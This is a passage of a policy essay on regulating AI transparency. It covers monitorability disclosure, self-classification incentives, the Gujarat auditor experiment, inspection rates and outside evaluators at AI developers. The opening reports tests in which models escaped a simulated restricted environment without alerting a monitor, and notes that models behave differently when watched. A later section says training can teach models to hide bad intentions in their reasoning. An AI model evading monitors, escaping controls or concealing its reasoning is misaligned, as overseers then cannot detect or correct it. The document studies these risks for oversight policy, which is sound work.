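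Another experiment tested whether models could get out of a simulated restricted environment without setting off an alarm from a monitor that saw only their actions. In the environment with the weakest protection, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model whose developer AISI did not name succeeded in 32%.

The 45% figure comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of the total. If the model refused at that rate in this environment, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. It could not read the model's reasoning, so the result provides little evidence about how readable that reasoning was.

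According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are being monitored. If a model behaves better under monitoring, its test scores will overstate how well it behaves the rest of the time.

Developers report a similar trend. The monitorability chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests by AISI as well as the company's own. As Davies and Bearman note, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors but still legible. A November study by OpenAI researchers, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), links the decline to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better can reason more without writing it down, and some design changes have the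 same effect. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as capabilities improve.

If they are right, opacity and risk will rise together among the leading models. Equally capable models will still sometimes differ in opacity, because developers can choose designs that hide different amounts of reasoning. In those cases, a measure of readability would add information that a compute threshold doesn't provide.

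### From disclosure to conditions

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would produce something like a brain scan that could reliably find a model's faults. He expected this within five to ten years. He asked legislators to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed requiring the tests themselves because the methods were so new that it was unclear what a law should demand.

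This request is modest, because a company could comply by disclosing that it made little use of interpretability, and the duty would be the same however opaque its model was. In a later essay, Amodei described transparency legislation and similar steps as "not enough", and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports his call for binding rules like those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs.

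Europe may already require some disclosure of monitorability. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has providers file with the Commission's AI Office the reports that Korbak and colleagues recommended. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for providers to show that they meet their duties.

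Under other proposals, what a developer may do would depend partly on opacity. Davies and Bearman describe one by Shah and Dragan, who want developers that move away from written reasoning to show that their models have not become harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan explains that each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

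Pachocki's proposal resembles the American bank guidance, in which complexity matters only once a model is material. Once a model is capable enough, its opacity determines whether the company may go further. The proposal's weak point is how it measures capability. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so a model could become much more capable without approaching the limit. The milestones for understanding would be even harder to define.

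AISI has been more cautious. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help developers establish good practice that could later inform technical standards, and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. This caution is reasonable while developers still measure monitorability in different ways, but it does not rule out requiring them to publish their results, which would help regulators find out which measures are reliable.

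### Models trained to look readable

The main objection to all these proposals is that developers would train their models to score well. If a law rewarded tidy reasoning, a developer could train its model to produce it, and the text might stop reflecting how the model reached its answer. Training that penalises a model for writing down bad intentions can teach it to hide them and still act on them. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing the reasoning to users because complaints could push developers to make it "look safe".

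Davies and Bearman reply that their five indicators specify what a developer should disclose but not which test it should run, so developers have less of a fixed target to train for. They accept that this only reduces the risk, and they also rely on having several indicators. Suppose a developer reports that its naturalness score has risen from 3.0 to 3.8 while uplift has fallen from 25 points to 5. A reader who saw both figures would want to know why the text had become easier to read but much less useful to a monitor.

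The case for several indicators is convincing, because it is harder to fake the detection of planted misbehaviour than to write pleasant prose. Leaving the test open is less satisfactory, because developers can choose tests that flatter them, and their results will not be comparable. A regulator could instead set the tests, keep the cases secret and change them regularly.

Another safeguard, proposed by Greenblatt and colleagues, is to report the longest computation a model could carry out without any readable intermediate step. This length depends on the model's design, so training the model to write more clearly would not change it. But it measures only how much reasoning could be hidden. An inspector would still have to find out what the model does, and whether its developer had trained it on how its reasoning looks. Davies and Bearman consider such training details hard to verify from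 outside the company, though evaluators working inside it might be able to.

A developer's temptation to cheat also depends on the consequences of a bad score. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor, received heavy criticism and released the model anyway, which suggests that disclosure alone does not stop a developer from releasing a model. But if the report had triggered heavier duties or delayed the release, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to choose more lenient tests. A law that attaches such consequences to a readability score should therefore not let the developer produce it.

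## Checking classifications: who decides, who inspects and who pays

A developer that scores its own model's readability and a vendor that decides whether its own recruitment tool is exempt are both tempted to choose the answer with fewer duties. Understating opacity or risk is profitable when it saves more in compliance costs than the expected sanction. A drafter can counter this by making detection more likely, increasing the sanction or reducing the saving. Detection deserves the most attention, because a large fine deters nobody if the regulator never finds the violation.

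### Who decides the tier

Letting the company classify its own system is the cheapest option, since the company knows the system best, but this does nothing to detect wrong classifications. In *High-risk AI transparency?*, Söderlund (2025) points out that the EU AI Act relies mostly on companies' own assessments even for high-risk systems, and argues that this may limit what inspectors achieve despite their wide powers to see confidential material.

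A large company can assign the review of a classification to a unit that did not build the system, as British banks do with their model ratings. This makes someone more likely to notice a false claim, but it helps the regulator only if the company has to record disagreements. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects a bank to make a suitable senior manager responsible for its model risk framework. A transparency law could go further and fine that manager for a knowingly false classification, adding a penalty that the company could not treat as a business expense. Internal review probably works better in banks than it would elsewhere, because a bank loses money when it underrates a loan model, while a vendor loses nothing when it underrates a hiring tool. A vendor with ten employees also has no independent unit to do the review.

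Paid outside assessors help catch wrong classifications only if they don't profit from being lenient. The Gujarat experiment below shows how poorly outside assessment can work when companies choose and pay their assessors.

Having the regulator decide every case detects the most wrong classifications, because someone outside the company reviews each claim before the product goes on sale. It is also slow. If 10,000 companies a year claimed the lower tier and each claim took two days to review, the regulator would need about 90 full-time reviewers, who would mostly rely on what the companies chose to tell them.

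A workable compromise is to let companies classify their own systems but allow them to ask the regulator for a binding ruling. A company that follows the ruling is safe from sanctions as long as it described its system truthfully. If a company had doubts and did not ask, it would find it harder to claim an honest mistake.

### Which tier applies if nobody proves anything

A drafter also has to choose which tier applies before there is any evidence about a system. If the default is the lighter tier, the regulator has to prove that a system belongs in the heavier one, so a company can gain by keeping few records. If the default is the heavier tier, a company that files nothing owes the full duties. The regulator then only has to show that the company sells the product and has filed nothing, which is much easier than proving how far recruiters rely on a ranking. The heavier default therefore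 raises the chance of a successful case without extra inspections.

Putting systems in the heavier tier by default does not stop a company from filing a false claim, and it is expensive for makers of harmless products. If the default applied to all software, the developer of a recipe app would have to argue that the app belongs in the lighter tier. It would be sensible to apply the heavier default to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit and medical care, and the lighter one to everything else. For the listed uses, "we don't know" should count as a reason to stay in the heavier tier. Canada's questionnaire instead gives an unknown answer the lowest score.

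### What to file, and who can read it

A company claiming the lighter tier should have to make statements that an inspector can test. An inspector can check in ten minutes whether "the tool displays no score, ranking or recommendation, and lists applicants in order of arrival", but "the tool only assists recruiters" is too vague to be much use. The filing should also include screenshots of what the user sees and copies of the sales material, and an executive should sign it. Specific statements make a violation easier to prove, and a separate penalty for false statements increases the total punishment.

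The public needs only a short entry with the product's name, its purpose and the reason for the lighter tier, which is roughly what the EU register of exempt systems contains. Customers and competitors can compare the entry with the product, and the Hamburg dispute over a dermatology app showed that competitors have a strong motive to do so. Requiring employers and hospitals to use only registered products for the listed uses would also discourage vendors from staying off the register, because they would lose sales.

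Inspectors should be able to see everything else, including test results and source code. Söderlund calls this "qualified transparency", an idea that draws on the work of the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. An expert body gets full access but has to keep what it learns confidential. The body also needs to be impartial and have the power to act on what it finds.

### How inspectors choose their cases

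Regulators often wait for complaints. This is economical, but people cannot complain about a system they have never heard of. Inspectors can also pick suspicious cases, such as filings that do not match the vendor's website. Inspectors find more violations per visit this way, but a vendor that keeps its statements consistent can expect to avoid these inspections.

Random selection gives every company that claims the lighter tier a known chance of inspection. The regulator can also use the results to estimate how common false claims are, which it cannot do from complaints. If inspectors check 400 randomly chosen claims and find 60 wrong, the estimated error rate is 15%, plus or minus about 3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin depends mainly on the number of checks, so 400 checks give about the same precision in a market of 100,000 products as in one of 10,000.

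A regulator should therefore check enough claims at random to measure the error rate and assign its remaining inspectors to complaints and suspicious filings. It should publish the share of claims it checks at random but not announce which ones.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experiment on who should choose and pay an assessor took place in the Indian state of Gujarat and included random checks. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay an outside auditor and submit a yearly audit. As safeguards, auditors need a new certificate every two years, can audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

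Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that the safeguards achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

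| | Existing system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely readings matched the re-checks |

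Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the existing system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 23 percentage points less likely to do so, a fall of about 80%. The improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones, because some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants under the new rules.

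In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The new rules didn't change the penalties, but they made the regulator more likely to learn how much a plant actually polluted.

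The researchers introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much each one contributed, although they have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A side payment from the plant could cancel out the effect of a higher fee, and re-checks would be a weak incentive if the auditor still needed the plant to rehire it.

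The new rules had no clear effect on plants that avoided the audit. In each year and in both groups, between 26% and 36% of plants submitted no report. Some had closed or turned out not to need one, but others took the risk of not filing. Similarly, better assessors will not catch an AI vendor that denies its product is covered.

### How far this applies to AI assessors

A college can repeat an auditor's sulphur dioxide reading with the same instruments. Some claims about AI are almost as easy to recheck, such as whether a tool displays a score or how accurate it is on a fixed set of cases. For these claims, a drafter can copy the Gujarat design closely, as long as the vendor keeps the version the assessor tested.

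Influence on decisions is harder to measure because two assessors could watch the same recruiter and disagree. The method does not work at all where nobody knows what to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. A second assessor could repeat such a test and get the same misleading score.

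Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the study, and more of them wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. Only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and they specialise, so random assignment might send a team to a problem it does not understand. This is much less of an obstacle for recruitment tools and credit models, which many statisticians can test.

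### Steps, slopes and the place just below the line

The false readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit, presumably because a plant that passed by a wide margin would have looked suspicious. Companies also cluster just below other legal thresholds. Many French labour laws apply from 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that unusually many firms stay just below that number.

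Some companies that seem to have stopped growing just below a threshold may only have under-reported their headcount. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), at France's Institut des politiques publiques, found much less bunching below the threshold in headcounts calculated from payroll records than in those the companies declared. A regulator that sees a cluster below a threshold should therefore check the declared figures against an independent source before concluding that companies really changed.

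If duties rise gradually with a system's risk score instead of jumping at a threshold, a company saves less by slightly understating the score. Suppose duties cost EUR 500 for systems scoring below 50 and EUR 20,500 for all others. A company whose system scores 52 saves EUR 20,000 by reporting 49. If each point instead adds EUR 400 to the cost, the same lie saves EUR 1,200. With a 5% chance of detection, the sanction has to exceed EUR 400,000 to make the lie unprofitable under the threshold, but only EUR 24,000 under the gradual scale.

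But a company that understates its score by 40 points still saves EUR 16,000 under the scale. Many duties also cannot be divided, since half a bias test is of little use. A drafter can get part of the scale's benefit by adding duties one at a time as the stakes rise. But even small steps attract some gaming. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) showed that carmakers adjusted their vehicles' fuel economy ratings to land just on the favourable side of the cut-offs in American taxes and labels.

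### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, the two AI developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's, and stated that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

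A company can redact an outside inspector's evidence even when it isn't paying the inspector. In November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, and held about fifteen interviews. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

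A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Commercial secrecy is a fair reason not to publish evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a public body that can keep it confidential. A parliamentary committee may be less suited to keeping evidence confidential than a regulator is.

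OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo's pilot is the longer of the two whose length is public. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors.

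Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can have non-public information redacted. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It receives no payment. It can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

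Transluce itself says this is not comparable to the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

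The pilots improve on earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. But both companies have changed only some of the incentives that were changed in Gujarat. METR and Transluce took no fee for this work, yet the developer still chooses its evaluators and decides whether they return. Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, on terms that OpenAI has not yet agreed to, and could lose that opportunity if it offends the company.

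Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no established system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

A law could keep evaluators' access but give the regulator control over it. The regulator would choose evaluators from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers and receive the unredacted report. The developer could still ask for redactions in the public version. Public authorities would then be more likely to learn of problems. At present, an evaluation helps them do so only if the evaluator can describe the problem without the redacted evidence.

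### A rule worked through for 100 systems

One rule can combine these choices. Every system gets a basic file of about two pages, which states its purpose, the people it affects, its inputs, the type of model and what the user sees. Systems for listed high-stakes uses also need a technical file, test results and arrangements for human oversight. Unless the model in such a system is of a simple type and below a size limit, the provider also pays into a central pool for further testing, and the regulator assigns the tester at random. Every year, inspectors check one in five claims that a system belongs in the low tier.

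Suppose the rule covers 100 systems, of which 20 are high-stakes, and 8 of those 20 are too complex to explain. All the figures here are assumptions. The assumed EUR 20,000 for extra duties is the middle of the range that the medical device expert gave in the Commission's cost study for a small firm's file and internal testing.

| Part of the rule | Assumed unit cost | Number | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
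| Basic file | 10 hours at EUR 60 | 100 | EUR 60,000 |
| Extra duties for high stakes | EUR 20,000 | 20 | EUR 400,000 |
| Further testing of unexplainable systems | 25 days at EUR 1,000 | 8 | EUR 200,000 |
| Repeating one in five of those tests in part | EUR 10,000 | 1.6 on average | EUR 16,000 |
| Random checks of low-tier claims | 3 days at EUR 1,000 | 16 | EUR 48,000 |
| Total | | | EUR 724,000 |

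The average cost is EUR 7,240 per system, but a low-stakes provider pays only EUR 600 for its file, plus any levy for the checks. Imposing the extra duties on all 100 systems would cost EUR 2 million before any further testing. A rule based only on risk would cost EUR 400,000, without the basic files, the further testing or the checks. Suppose 50 of the 80 low-stakes systems were also too complex to explain. A rule that imposed the same EUR 20,000 of duties based only on opacity would then cost EUR 1.16 million and still leave 12 high-stakes systems with no duties.

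The total depends most on how many systems are high-stakes. If 40 are high-stakes instead of 20, and 16 of them are unexplainable, the total rises to about EUR 1.33 million.

Whether the rule deters providers from understating their tier depends on how often inspectors can prove a claim false, as well as how often they check. A provider that falsely claims the low tier saves EUR 20,000 with a simple model and EUR 45,000 with a complex one. If inspectors check 20% of claims and can prove 80% of the false ones they check, the chance of a sanction is 16% a year. To outweigh the saving, the sanction has to exceed EUR 125,000 for the simple model and about EUR 281,000 for the complex one. Both amounts are below the EUR 300,000 maximum that the AI Act sets for a vendor with a turnover of EUR 10 million.

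If inspectors could prove only a quarter of the false claims, the sanctions would have to be EUR 400,000 and EUR 900,000, well above that maximum. The tier should therefore depend on what an inspector can see, such as how the product is used and what it displays, rather than on how much attention busy recruiters give it.

Of the four example systems, the music recommender would need only the basic file, though it might face a random check. The welfare formula would also need the extra duties, but not further testing, because anyone can follow the calculation. The triage tool would need the basic file, the extra duties and further testing. The meeting-room spreadsheet would need a basic file too, which is a waste of money, so a drafter could reasonably exempt tools that organisations build for their own trivial tasks.

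### Costs for small firms, scarce inspectors and unread files

Small firms have a legitimate complaint about this rule. A start-up with a complex triage tool and a turnover of EUR 200,000 would spend almost a quarter of that turnover on the first year's duties. The regulator could scale the levy by turnover, and a government that wants small competitors in medicine or hiring could pay part of the testing cost. The AI Act provides lower fines for small firms, but this is a less attractive concession because it weakens deterrence without saving an honest firm anything.

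The Gujarat experiment doesn't show what firms will accept, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. Plants might have resisted the new rules if they had had to pay 45,000 rupees.

Inspectors are scarce as well. Söderlund expects national authorities to struggle with the range of duties the AI Act gives them. Under the rule above, a regulator overseeing 10,000 systems would make 1,600 random checks a year. These would take 4,800 working days, or about 22 people's work. With half as many inspectors, it could check one claim in ten, but it would need sanctions twice as large to have the same effect. It could also check recruitment and credit systems first, because rejected applicants are least likely to discover false claims there. Announcing a 20% inspection rate but checking only 2% would be worse than announcing and checking 5%, because companies would soon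 notice the difference.

The remaining worry is that nobody will read the files. Gujarat had this problem before the experiment. The regulator considered the audits unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review. Companies went to court to have the requirement abolished because the regulator did not follow up on the reports. The companies lost, but their complaint was reasonable. American health regulators abolished their model cards after doubts about whether doctors found them useful.

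Random checks guarantee that an inspector reads at least some of the files, and companies do not know in advance which ones. The regulator should also specify who each item on the form is for, and delete any item that no inspector, buyer or affected person has used within two or three years.
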